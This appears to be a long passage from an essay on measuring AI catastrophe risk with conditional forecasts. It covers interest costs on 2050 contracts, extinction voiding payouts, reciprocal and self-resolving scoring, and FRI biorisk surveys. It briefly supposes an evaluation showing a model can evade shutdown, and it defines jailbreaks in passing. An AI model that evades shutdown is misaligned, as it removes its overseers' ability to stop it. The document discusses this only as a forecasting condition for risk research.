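Take a trader who gives U a 5% chance and doesn't mind risk. A Yes contract has an expected payout of 5 cents in 2050, which is worth 1.95 cents now. The trader will buy Yes only below that price. A No contract has an expected payout of 95 cents, worth about 37 cents now, so the trader will buy No only if Yes costs more than 63 cents. At any price between about 2 and 63 cents, the trader does better by staying out. For a belief p, an interest rate r and a wait of t years, the limits are:

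- Buy Yes below p / (1 + r)^t.
- Buy No when Yes costs more than 1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)^t.

The range widens quickly with the length of the wait:

| Wait | Prices at which a trader who believes 5% stays out |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.8 to 8.7 cents |
| 5 years | 4.1 to 21.9 cents |
| 10 years | 3.4 to 35.8 cents |
| 24 years | 2.0 to 62.9 cents |
| 74 years | 0.3 to 94.8 cents |

Nearly all of the range of prices at which a trader won't bet lies above the trader's own estimate. Betting against an unlikely event means putting up most of a dollar to win a few cents, so the lost interest mainly deters people who think the price is too high. Prices of distant catastrophes will therefore tend to be too high, and U could trade at 30 cents even if every trader put its probability at 5%.

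More liquidity doesn't narrow the range. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* imagines creating 100 questions about AI on Polymarket with $1 million of liquidity each. That could work very well for questions that resolve within a year or two. On a question about 2050, the subsidy lets a trader buy more contracts at a given price, but each contract still ties up money for 24 years. The trader who could make $12 by correcting the price from 10% to 15% wouldn't start, because a contract costs 10 cents and the 15 cents they expect from it in 2050 are worth less than 6 cents today.

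These calculations assume that the trader holds the contract until it resolves. Someone who expects bad news about AI next year might buy at 10 cents and plan to sell at 20, so prices inside the range can still move when news arrives. But traders who plan to sell early are forecasting what others will pay, and those buyers will face the same long wait. Traders using mana don't give up bank interest, but a skilled user who puts mana in a market closing in 2100 can't use it to win more in other markets.

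### Ways to shorten or pay for the wait

The most direct remedy is to invest the stakes and add the return to the payout. If the exchange earns 4% a year and passes it all on, a winning contract pays $2.56 in 2050, and the trader who puts the probability at 5% will buy Yes below 5 cents and No when Yes costs more. The exchange has to match the return traders could get elsewhere. If it pays 3% instead of 4%, the trader still won't trade when Yes costs between about 4 and 25 cents. A 1% yearly chance that the exchange will go bankrupt and lose the stakes would keep the trader out over about the same range, and few people can be sure that a prediction market will still exist in 2050.

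Platforms could also offer loans. If the platform immediately lends back 90% of the stake without interest, and the trader repays it in 2050, the range shrinks to between about 4 and 18 cents. But a losing trader may never repay, and a contract that could end up worthless is poor security for a loan. A combination of contracts can be safe. The Yes and No pair in the Manifold example will pay 100 mana whatever happens to U, so a platform that recognized this could lend against the pair with little risk. Hanson lists this among the design problems for combined markets, because users must be able to cover their bets but the rules shouldn't needlessly stop them from using old bets as collateral for new ones.

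Scoring forecasters for reputation avoids locking up money but doesn't shorten the wait. On Metaculus, lbiii's question about extinction opened on August 11, 2024, and is due to resolve in July 2100, so forecasters over the age of 30 are unlikely to learn their scores. The spot-scoring time was three days after the question opened, and anyone who joined later is too late for the spot score. That includes at least 32 of the 76 people who had forecast by October 2025, since only 44 had done so by January 2025.

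Forecasters can also stake their reputations on something that happens sooner. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues propose that opposing schools of thought agree in advance how much a given result should change their minds, with a public scorecard to encourage them to keep their word. A conditional pair is well suited to this. A skeptic could commit now to raising their estimate of U from 0.1% to 1% if the evaluation finding appears, and everyone could check in March 2028 whether the skeptic had done so. However, a skeptic who kept this promise would score well even if 1% were badly wrong.

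A market on a later forecast can also pay traders early, but only if that forecast is due soon. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* depends on whether the median answer in the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI is above 5%. It had 29 traders and a price of 64%. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* also relies on a poll of experts, who will judge how high the risk from AI really looked in 2023, but its creator plans to hold the poll in 2100. It had 17 traders. One of them asked how the market should resolve if the creator has died by then.

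For the invented pair, an exchange could sell a contract that pays one cent for each percentage point of the median P(U) that a named panel gives in March 2028, with a refund if C hasn't happened. If the wait is 18 months, a trader who expects a median of 15% would decline to trade only at prices between about 14 and 20 cents. If the contract instead paid out on U itself in 2050, a trader who gave U a 15% chance would decline to trade at prices between 6 and 67 cents.

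The drawback is that traders now profit by predicting the panel's opinion, whether or not that opinion is right. If they expect the panel to overreact to the finding, they should price in the overreaction. Panel members shouldn't trade, and they would have to make their forecasts without looking at the market, or the panel and the market could end up copying each other. With those rules, a market on a later forecast still seems the most practical way to get real trading on a pair about 2050. Its price should be labeled with the panel's name so that readers don't mistake it for a direct forecast of U.

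### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

More trading would not help much if nobody can forecast decades ahead, and there is little evidence on whether anyone can. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found many too vague to score. Others are precise but practically impossible to check, sometimes because nobody reliably measures what they predicted anymore. AI forecasts that rely on METR's tasks could easily have the same problem.

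Tetlock and colleagues have the best data on forecasts over 25 years, which Astral Codex Ten calls the "lone bright spot" in this area. They asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. All of these forecasts could be scored by 2022.

The researchers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They compared the forecasters with a simple rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

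| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: true average rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: true average rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Even at 25 years, both groups beat the simple rule on both topics. The nuclear specialists did especially well, giving an average 72% chance to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for everyone else. A follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), reports how often a forecaster would give a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that went nuclear than to one that didn't. At 25 years, the figure was 97% for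 specialists and 89% for the others. On borders, the same measure fell from 86% at 5 years to 75% at 25, and specialists had no advantage.

A possible explanation, which the commentary takes from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, is that nuclear programs follow fairly regular steps while borders change for many unrelated reasons. AI catastrophe looks more like border changes because people have proposed many routes to it, and nobody has seen one completed.

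In the same study, Tetlock and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of forecasters and averaged their answers. Larger groups were usually more accurate, though each extra person helped less, and the benefit of size was greatest for forecasts 25 years out. This is some evidence for getting more than two people to trade. But the forecasters answered separately, while traders can see the price and copy it, so 50 traders may provide much less information than 50 independent forecasts. Averaging also can't remove an error that everyone shares, and according to Astral Codex Ten, leading forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

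The study is a weak guide to the invented pair for other reasons too. The researchers deliberately chose topics in which between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years, and they describe the questions as easy ones from a placid period of history. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10% and were told to round down to zero if the probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. About 65% of all answers were zero. A forecaster who believed 2.5% and one who believed 0.1% would both have answered zero, even though this is the sort of disagreement people have about AI risk.

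Forecasters also make mistakes over long periods. If an event has a steady 10% chance of happening every five years, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people in the study who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than this formula implies. Anyone running the pair could therefore also ask for P(U) by 2030 and 2040, and ask forecasters to explain answers that barely rise. Such answers aren't necessarily mistakes, because AI risk may vary from year to year.

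The closest parallel to U in the study is a 1997 question about the use of nuclear weapons in combat. The nuclear specialists gave this an 11% chance within 25 years, and the others gave it 18%. No nuclear attack occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had occurred before 2007, they would have scored worse than the others (0.85 versus 0.73 across the 10-year and 25-year forecasts). A single outcome can't show which group judged the risk correctly. For the next 50 years, the two groups gave nearly the same forecasts, 29% and 30%.

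Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives another reason to doubt that skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. Good forecasters learn that things usually change more slowly than people expect, which helps with questions about next month but may mislead them about the next 25 years. They can't correct this through practice, because each long-range forecast takes decades to score.

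Waiting until 2050 wouldn't settle much for the invented pair either. If U hasn't happened by then, a forecaster who gave it 0.1% will score better than one who gave it 5%. But the first gave survival a 99.9% chance and the second gave it 95%, so survival favors the first by odds of only 1.05 to 1.

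## Rewarding forecasts of outcomes that nobody may survive

A correct bet on an ordinary event in 2050 pays out eventually, but a correct bet on human extinction is worthless to the trader, because nobody is left to pay and there is nothing to buy. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes the same problem on a smaller scale. A manager who wants to know the risk that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter promises to pay an employee afterwards for an accurate forecast. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the employee does best to answer zero, whatever the true risk.

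The invented outcome U is the death of more than 10% of humanity, so it includes disasters that most people would survive and on which traders could still collect. But traders who care only about money will ignore any future that ends in extinction, so the price of U will reflect only the futures in which they survive to collect.

### The effect on each branch

Suppose the 15% risk given C consists of a 5% risk of a catastrophe that people survive and a 10% risk of extinction, and that the 2.5% risk given not-C consists of 2% and 0.5% respectively.

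| | C happens | C doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Survivable catastrophe | 5% | 2% |
| Extinction | 10% | 0.5% |
| Full probability of U | 15% | 2.5% |
| Price if traders care only about money | 5.6 cents | 2.0 cents |

C happens in 200 of the thousand futures. Ten of these end in a survivable catastrophe, 20 in extinction and 170 in neither. At a price of 15 cents, buyers would still lose $25.50 across the 170 futures without a catastrophe, but they would now gain only $8.50 across the ten with a survivable one. Gains and losses balance at a price of 10/180 of a dollar, or about 5.6 cents. If s is the probability of a survivable catastrophe given C, and e is the probability of extinction given C, the break-even price in dollars is s / (1 − e).

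Both prices are too low, but the price in the C branch is off by much more. The forecaster believes the finding makes catastrophe six times as likely, while the prices imply less than three times. The gap between the branches shrinks from 12.5 percentage points to 3.5. Anyone who calculated the finding's VOI from these prices would get 0.0046 bits instead of 0.0295, and might drop a good question.

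The price given C can even fall below the price given not-C, which would make a very dangerous finding look reassuring. If the 15% consisted of 1% survivable catastrophe and 14% extinction, the price given C would be 1.2 cents, compared with 2.0 cents given not-C.

A low chance of payment does no harm in itself, as with called-off bets. Extinction is a problem because it cancels the payment only when the answer is Yes.

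### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets that the world will end cannot collect if it does. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will soon end the world, avoided this problem by agreeing that Caplan would pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan, 2017).

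Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, so he would still win after a disaster that killed 99% of humanity. If Yudkowsky dies first, his main heir takes over the debt, provided they inherited more than $200 from him.

The stakes show roughly how likely the pessimist must think doom is for the bet to be worth taking. If money grows by 2% a year after inflation, the future $200 was worth about $155 in 2017, so Yudkowsky gains on average only if the chance of doom by 2030 is above 35%. If money grows by 5.5% a year, he breaks even when the chance of doom is zero. Caplan therefore sees the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. Yudkowsky may not have been betting for the money. Caplan had a perfect record in public bets, and the terms say, presumably as a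 joke, that Yudkowsky was trying to use that record to save the world.

Few people have followed them. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe $500 plus inflation if the world survives to 2030. The bet has less than four years to run and favors Colbourn only if the chance of doom in that time is about 46% or more. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet, which runs to the end of 2027. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. His opponent put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million.

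The optimist mainly worries about being repaid. A pessimist who sets aside enough to guarantee repayment gains nothing from the advance, and one who spends it may be unable to repay. Caplan also argues that people who took AI doom seriously would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claims to be doing so. That is a fair challenge to someone nearly certain of doom, but a person who puts doom by 2030 at 20% would see an 80% chance of having to repay the loan.

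A conditional version is easy to design. If the finding appears, the optimist pays the pessimist $100 in March 2028, and the pessimist repays it at the end of 2050 if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, the fair repayment is $111.11 if the risk of extinction is 10% when the finding appears, and $100.50 if the risk is 0.5% when it doesn't. These two sums provide the information missing from the market prices.

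Over nearly 23 years, however, the effect of extinction risk on the repayment is hard to distinguish from the effect of interest. Someone who expects money to grow by 4% a year and gives extinction a 10% chance should accept a repayment of about $272, almost the same as the roughly $273 that someone who expects 4.5% growth and no risk should accept. Advance payment therefore suits short deadlines and people whose estimates differ enormously, and it can't measure a 10% risk by 2050.

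### Scoring disasters that people survive

An organizer can instead ask only about disasters that leave most people alive. If U excluded extinction, honest forecasts in the example would be 5% and 2%, and the prices of 5.6 and 2.0 cents would be nearly right.

The probability of extinction then has to be estimated another way, and multiplying the probability of a survivable catastrophe by a fixed ratio won't work. Given not-C, extinction is a quarter as likely as a survivable catastrophe. The same ratio given C would put extinction at 1.25%, but the forecaster believes it is 10%. A finding about a model's ability to evade shutdown could easily change the ratio, because it is evidence about whether people could stop a disaster once it had begun.

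Bettors can also choose an outcome that isn't necessarily a disaster. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet with Karnofsky, who expects AI to transform the world economy but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if such a change plausibly happens by the end of 2044. The change would qualify if, for example, inflation-adjusted world output reached at least four times an earlier level. The winner can probably collect, but Caplan is the judge of a bet in which he has money at stake. A win for Karnofsky could also be evidence that AI is powerful but not necessarily that it is dangerous.

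### Rewarding predictions of other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring lets an organizer pay forecasters without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, by comparing their answers with other people's. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes the method for questions that nobody can resolve. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that have no contact. Members of each group share evidence, then each predicts the other group's median forecast. The organizer pays more for closer predictions.

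Suppose the second group's medians for the invented pair are 14% given C and 3% given not-C. A member of the first group who entered 15% and 2.5% would be off by 1 and 0.5 percentage points and would earn nearly the full prize. A member who entered the distorted prices of 5.6% and 2.0% would be off by 8.4 points on the first question.

The organizer can pay as soon as both groups finish. Payment doesn't depend on which branch later comes true, so forecasters have equal reason to work on both. A dishonest evaluator who enters 90% on the C branch and then makes sure C fails will lose money, whereas the same trick carries no penalty on Metaculus.

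People rewarded for predicting each other's answers may not forecast honestly. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and that they win a prize if all three answers match. They could all write zero without doing any work, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all build a serious model and write 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the serious work, 500 million is the only answer that can win.

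Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this with a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. If everyone expects others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes the Schelling point.

This reasoning assumes that everyone who works hard will arrive at the same forecast, but FRI's adversarial collaboration showed that they don't on AI risk. In a reciprocal contest, both concerned and skeptical forecasters would have to guess who was in the other group. If that group came mostly from one camp, that camp's forecast would score best. An organizer could recruit two groups from each camp and have each predict the other's forecasts, but the contest would then produce a separate answer for each camp.

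### How the method did in experiments

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. They asked members of the public to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly divided participants into three groups and told one that accuracy would earn a prize, another that the prize depended on matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third that winners would be drawn by lot. After exclusions for carelessness and similar problems, 1,284 people remained.

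The table gives each group's median error. Zero is the average error of the people with no incentive to be accurate, and lower numbers are better.

| Group | People | Error of the central forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
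| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as ordinary scoring on the first measure (p = .40) and slightly worse on the second (p = .03). It clearly worked better than no incentive on both measures.

That is encouraging, but the test was easier than extinction would be. Lehmann points out that participants predicted the forecasts of a separate panel of superforecasters, whom they may have trusted to be close to the truth, instead of splitting into two groups that predicted each other. The researchers also scored the superforecasters against the real outcomes, which gave them a reason to be accurate that nobody would have when forecasting extinction.

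A second study came closer to the real use. In August 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19 and how many lives each of 13 policies would save if the government introduced it immediately. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

However, their combined median for deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, but the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and the count had nearly reached 317,000 by the end of September. Other forecasters also expected too few deaths in 2020, so the scoring method probably didn't cause the error. Still, two independent teams can agree closely about policies and be badly wrong about the size of the disaster.

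Afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by 15% on average. That distortion is small, but these forecasters had reputations for accuracy and only two weeks to find ways around the rules.

The most relevant result for rare catastrophes comes from a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues, which Lehmann reviews. It tested proxy scoring, which is closely related to reciprocal scoring. The organizer scores each person against a combination of everyone's forecasts. On low-probability events, this improved accuracy significantly over having no incentive, and did as well as scoring against the outcome. But Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 such methods, calls the evidence for them "sparse and weak" and doesn't yet recommend using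 them for policy. Although reciprocal scoring is simple to explain, many of the methods are so complicated that participants can't work out how to earn more by being honest, so the reward doesn't encourage honesty.

### Whether agreement is worth paying for

One objection to these methods is that they reward people for agreeing, whether or not they are right. Lehmann gives the example of a game in which two players win by giving a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should type just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species, so the expert's more specific knowledge is lost.

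The same could happen with AI risk. Suppose a forecaster who has seen unpublished tests believes U has a 60% chance given C, but expects the other group's median to be 10%. The forecaster earns the most by entering 10%, so the organizer never learns that anyone had reason to worry.

Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make such secrets rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This argument is convincing for their example, an obscure article in a foreign language, but much less so for a laboratory's confidential results. If each person's chance is 1%, the whole team misses the evidence 61% of the time, and one person who does find it still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

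Their remedies for laziness and cheating are more practical. Organizers can keep team membership anonymous, require visible contributions to the discussion, and reward good written explanations. They can also use more than two teams, so that a forecaster gains less from having a friend on one of them. None of these measures helps against an error that all the teams share.

As a simple precaution, the organizer can ask forecasters for both their own belief and their prediction of the other group's median, and pay only for the second. The forecaster with the unpublished tests could then enter 60% and 10%. Forecasters would have no financial reason to answer the first question carefully, but they would have no reason to lie either, and the organizer could use a large gap between the two numbers to decide whom to talk to.

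### Markets that resolve to their own last forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies a similar idea to a market. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and enter their own. After each entry, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The final forecast then replaces the outcome. Everyone except the last few forecasters earns money if they moved the forecast toward the final one and loses money if they moved it away. The last few receive a flat fee.

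If r is the final forecast and b sets the size of the stakes, as in Hanson's market maker, a forecaster who changes the probability from "old" to "new" receives:

b × [r ln(new/old) + (1 − r) ln((1 − new)/(1 − old))]

With b at $1,000, the trader who raises the probability of U given C from 10% to 15% earns about $12 if the final forecast is also 15%, and loses about $11 if it is back at 10%. The $12 equals the average profit on the same trade in a market that settles on whether U happens, but it arrives within weeks and extinction can't cancel it.

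The flat fee addresses the incentive to exaggerate near the end of the market. Two confident forecasts that agree earn more than two hesitant ones, so a late forecaster might exaggerate to influence the last one. When enough people with fresh information come afterwards, one person's exaggeration hardly affects the final number. A sponsor who wants about 40 scored forecasters and judges that ten later ones are enough would give the market a 2% chance of closing after each forecast, for an average of 50 forecasters.

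The design also has an advantage over the prize that Anna, Bob and Charlie could win by each forecasting zero without any effort. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so they all earn nothing.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a forecaster then gains nothing by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof requires forecasters to start from shared assumptions about how evidence relates to the outcome, and to bring separate pieces of information. Forecasts of AI extinction fit these conditions poorly, because forecasters tend to read the same essays, and the concerned and skeptical groups interpret the same evidence differently. If the forecasters at the end all came from one group, the design would reward forecasts that match that group's view. Srinivasan and colleagues don't test the design on people, and they consider such tests the most important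 next step.

Other methods are meant to reward minority opinions. In choice-matching, which Karger and colleagues describe, each person answers a multiple-choice question and then predicts how everyone else will answer. Their score depends partly on how well people who chose the same answer made those predictions. People who think extinction is likely would therefore want to choose the same answer as others who think so, because those people's predictions resemble their own. This method also relies on shared starting assumptions, and it would be hard to explain to a large panel.

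### FRI's 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest attempt so far to use peer prediction on questions about extinction. FRI ran it from June to October 2022 with superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, published in March 2022, had argued that skill at predicting other forecasters' answers could supplement accuracy scores on questions where feedback comes too slowly.

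Participants gave their own estimates and predicted other participants' estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, bonuses went to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the others' estimates. The median expert put human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

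Participants who better predicted other participants' forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk from every source. This may be because better forecasters see less danger, or because people often assume that others think as they do. If most participants gave low estimates, anyone else who gave a low estimate would predict them well without special skill, and a worried participant would look like a poor forecaster even if the worry was correct. The tournament's results can't yet separate these explanations. It included many shorter-range questions, and FRI plans to compare accuracy on those resolving in 2024, 2030 and 2050. If the participants who predicted others well also prove accurate on the 2030 questions, their low risk estimates will deserve more weight.

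Better payment rules also can't fix every problem with small probabilities. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that researchers don't know how to get reliable forecasts of unlikely events, so the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. A reader commenting on FRI's announcement noted that in a related survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee replied that this probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

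### Points, play money and honesty

Metaculus points and Manifold's mana would be as worthless as dollars after extinction. A user who wants the highest possible score on an extinction question does best by entering the lowest probability the site allows, because forecasts can only be scored if people survive and the question resolves No.

The more likely a user thinks catastrophe is, the more they gain by understating the risk. Under Metaculus' Baseline score, someone who honestly enters 2% gets 97 points if humanity survives, and would get almost 100 for entering 0.1%. Someone who honestly enters 40% gets 26 points, so entering 0.1% instead would gain them about 74. If people responded to this incentive, the highest forecasts would disappear first.

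On the Metaculus question about AI extinction, the upper half of forecasters still averaged about 37% or more in January 2025, even though such high forecasts would lose them points in every future where anyone could check. They may have been sincere or just making a statement, but they weren't maximizing their scores. The low median of 1% is harder to interpret, because a real skeptic and a user exploiting the rules would enter the same number.

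Manifold's prices are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A trader who buys No on AI extinction can't lose in any future where mana still exists, so traders looking for a safe profit should push the price close to zero. Prices in the site's copy of the FRI series were as high as 45%, but with only two traders, probably nobody had bet against those prices.

Nobody seems to have measured directly how often forecasters exploit the asymmetry. A platform could do so by telling a random half of its users that an extinction question won't count toward their scores. If the other half gave lower probabilities, the difference would show how much the incentive matters. The difference might be close to zero on a question that resolves in 2100, because few current users expect to see their scores then, whatever the outcome.

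For the invented pair, the organizer should ask for the survivable and extinction parts of U separately on each branch. Ordinary scoring can handle the survivable part. For extinction, two panels can give their own beliefs without payment and predict each other's medians for a prize. An honest forecaster would then report 5% for the survivable part and 10% for extinction given C, and 2% and 0.5% given not-C. Readers could add the two figures on each branch to get the total for U. If the panels disagree widely, the organizer should publish both medians, because an average would hide the disagreement.

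## Asking expert panels and AI forecasters instead

A simpler way around the payment problem is to pay people for their time. An organizer recruits a panel, asks each member to forecast both branches of the pair in a survey, and pays them a fee for completing it. Members are paid long before 2050, so extinction can't prevent the payment. They also have as much reason to think about the unlikely branch as the likely one. Because the organizer sees each member's answers, they can calculate VOI for each person before averaging, which isn't possible with market prices.

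Paying experts a fee rewards them for finishing the survey, however poor their answers. A market is probably still better for a question that resolves within a year or so and attracts plenty of traders, and C itself could be such a question. But a market loses most of its advantages when the question is U given C in 2050.

A panel survey can also catch arithmetic mistakes. Suppose a member gives C a 20% chance and U a 5% chance, then enters 15% for U if C happens and 5% if it doesn't. Those two branches imply a P(U) of 7%, not 5%, so the survey can show the member the mismatch and let them choose which number to change. Many such mistakes probably come from copying P(U) into the not-C branch, when the absence of an alarming finding should lower the estimate slightly.

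### Biological risk if a model passes a test

The clearest example of a panel forecasting risk from evaluation results is a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, summarized in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). Participants estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, first as things stood and then under thirteen assumptions about what language models could do. When the assumption was a test result, they were to imagine that a model had achieved it in the first three months of 2026.

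In one of the thirteen, FRI's condition was that a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well someone can work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions within their own specialties.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
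|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| A model matches the best virology team on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their leading models' files private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The law would also require companies that make DNA and RNA to order to screen their customers and orders. By the experts' estimates, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

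Oddly, the test result raises the risk slightly more than the influenza assumption does. A high score on a troubleshooting test is a sign that AI might help amateurs make viruses, while the influenza assumption is that half of them can. The medians are uncertain enough that the difference may be noise, but people may also raise their estimates by a similar amount for anything that sounds alarming.

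Most participants expected no model to match the top virologists until after 2030. FRI then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, to measure how well human teams did on the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025. The model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the individual experts on questions in their own fields. FRI thinks models had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

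The condition came true within months of the survey, so the 0.3% estimate was soon out of date. Taken literally, the experts' answers then put the risk at 1.5%. They had also considered this result unlikely, since someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the test result can give that result at most a 20% chance. An organizer should therefore run the test on the latest models shortly before sending out the survey, and also ask for P(C), the probability that the condition is met by a given date.

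Taking the 1.5% literally may still be a mistake. Forecasters who expected such a result in the 2030s, but had to imagine it in early 2026, probably pictured a world in which AI in general had advanced surprisingly fast. Instead, a model became very good at one kind of exam. The forecast described the futures in which participants expected the condition to be met, and what actually happened may not have been typical of those futures.

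### What forecasters did when a real result arrived

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey, a rare case in which forecasters estimated a catastrophic risk both before and after learning the result of a relevant experiment.

The nonprofit Active Site ran the experiment, giving 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory with all the materials and very little instruction. They had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless type of virus. These are important steps in reconstructing a dangerous virus. Active Site randomly assigned some novices to use only the internet and the others to use language models from mid-2025 as well. Some of the models had no biosecurity safeguards. Before the results came in, FRI asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three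 tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, although the groups are small and the differences between them aren't statistically significant. The experiment could also easily have missed a moderate benefit from the models, because only about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other.

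The same 77 people put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, using a definition that included $1 trillion of damage as an alternative to 100,000 deaths. The first panel's baseline was also 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. FRI carried out this survey after August 2025, months after o3 had met that condition. If the first panel had predicted people's reactions well, the new figure should have been much higher than 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the two panels had different members and some of the second may not have known about o3's score.

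Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing that the models had barely helped anyone. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also became much more similar, perhaps because they had learned something. But they had also seen each other's forecasts, so some may have just moved toward the group.

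FRI also asked about hypothetical repeats of the experiment with 2026 models. If 25% of the novices with language models succeeded and only 5% of the others did, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. Parry and colleagues read the rising estimates as a sign that forecasters consider the experiment relevant, which seems right. But before the real results, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with models to succeed and put the risk at only 0.3%. A result of 25% a year later would roughly match that expectation, so it shouldn't more than double the risk estimate.

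This is not necessarily a mistake, because the imagined gap between the groups was wider than the one they had predicted, and the medians for different questions can come from different people. But some people probably treat any result named in a survey as bad news, without comparing it with what they already expected.

Asking for P(C) first, on the same page as the two branches, would make that comparison harder to skip.

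### The ninth wave of FRI's expert panel

FRI's standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks about a wider range of outcomes. Its ninth survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. For an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert's answers for 2050 (1% with slow AI progress and 5% with rapid) are part of a longer series:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
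|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

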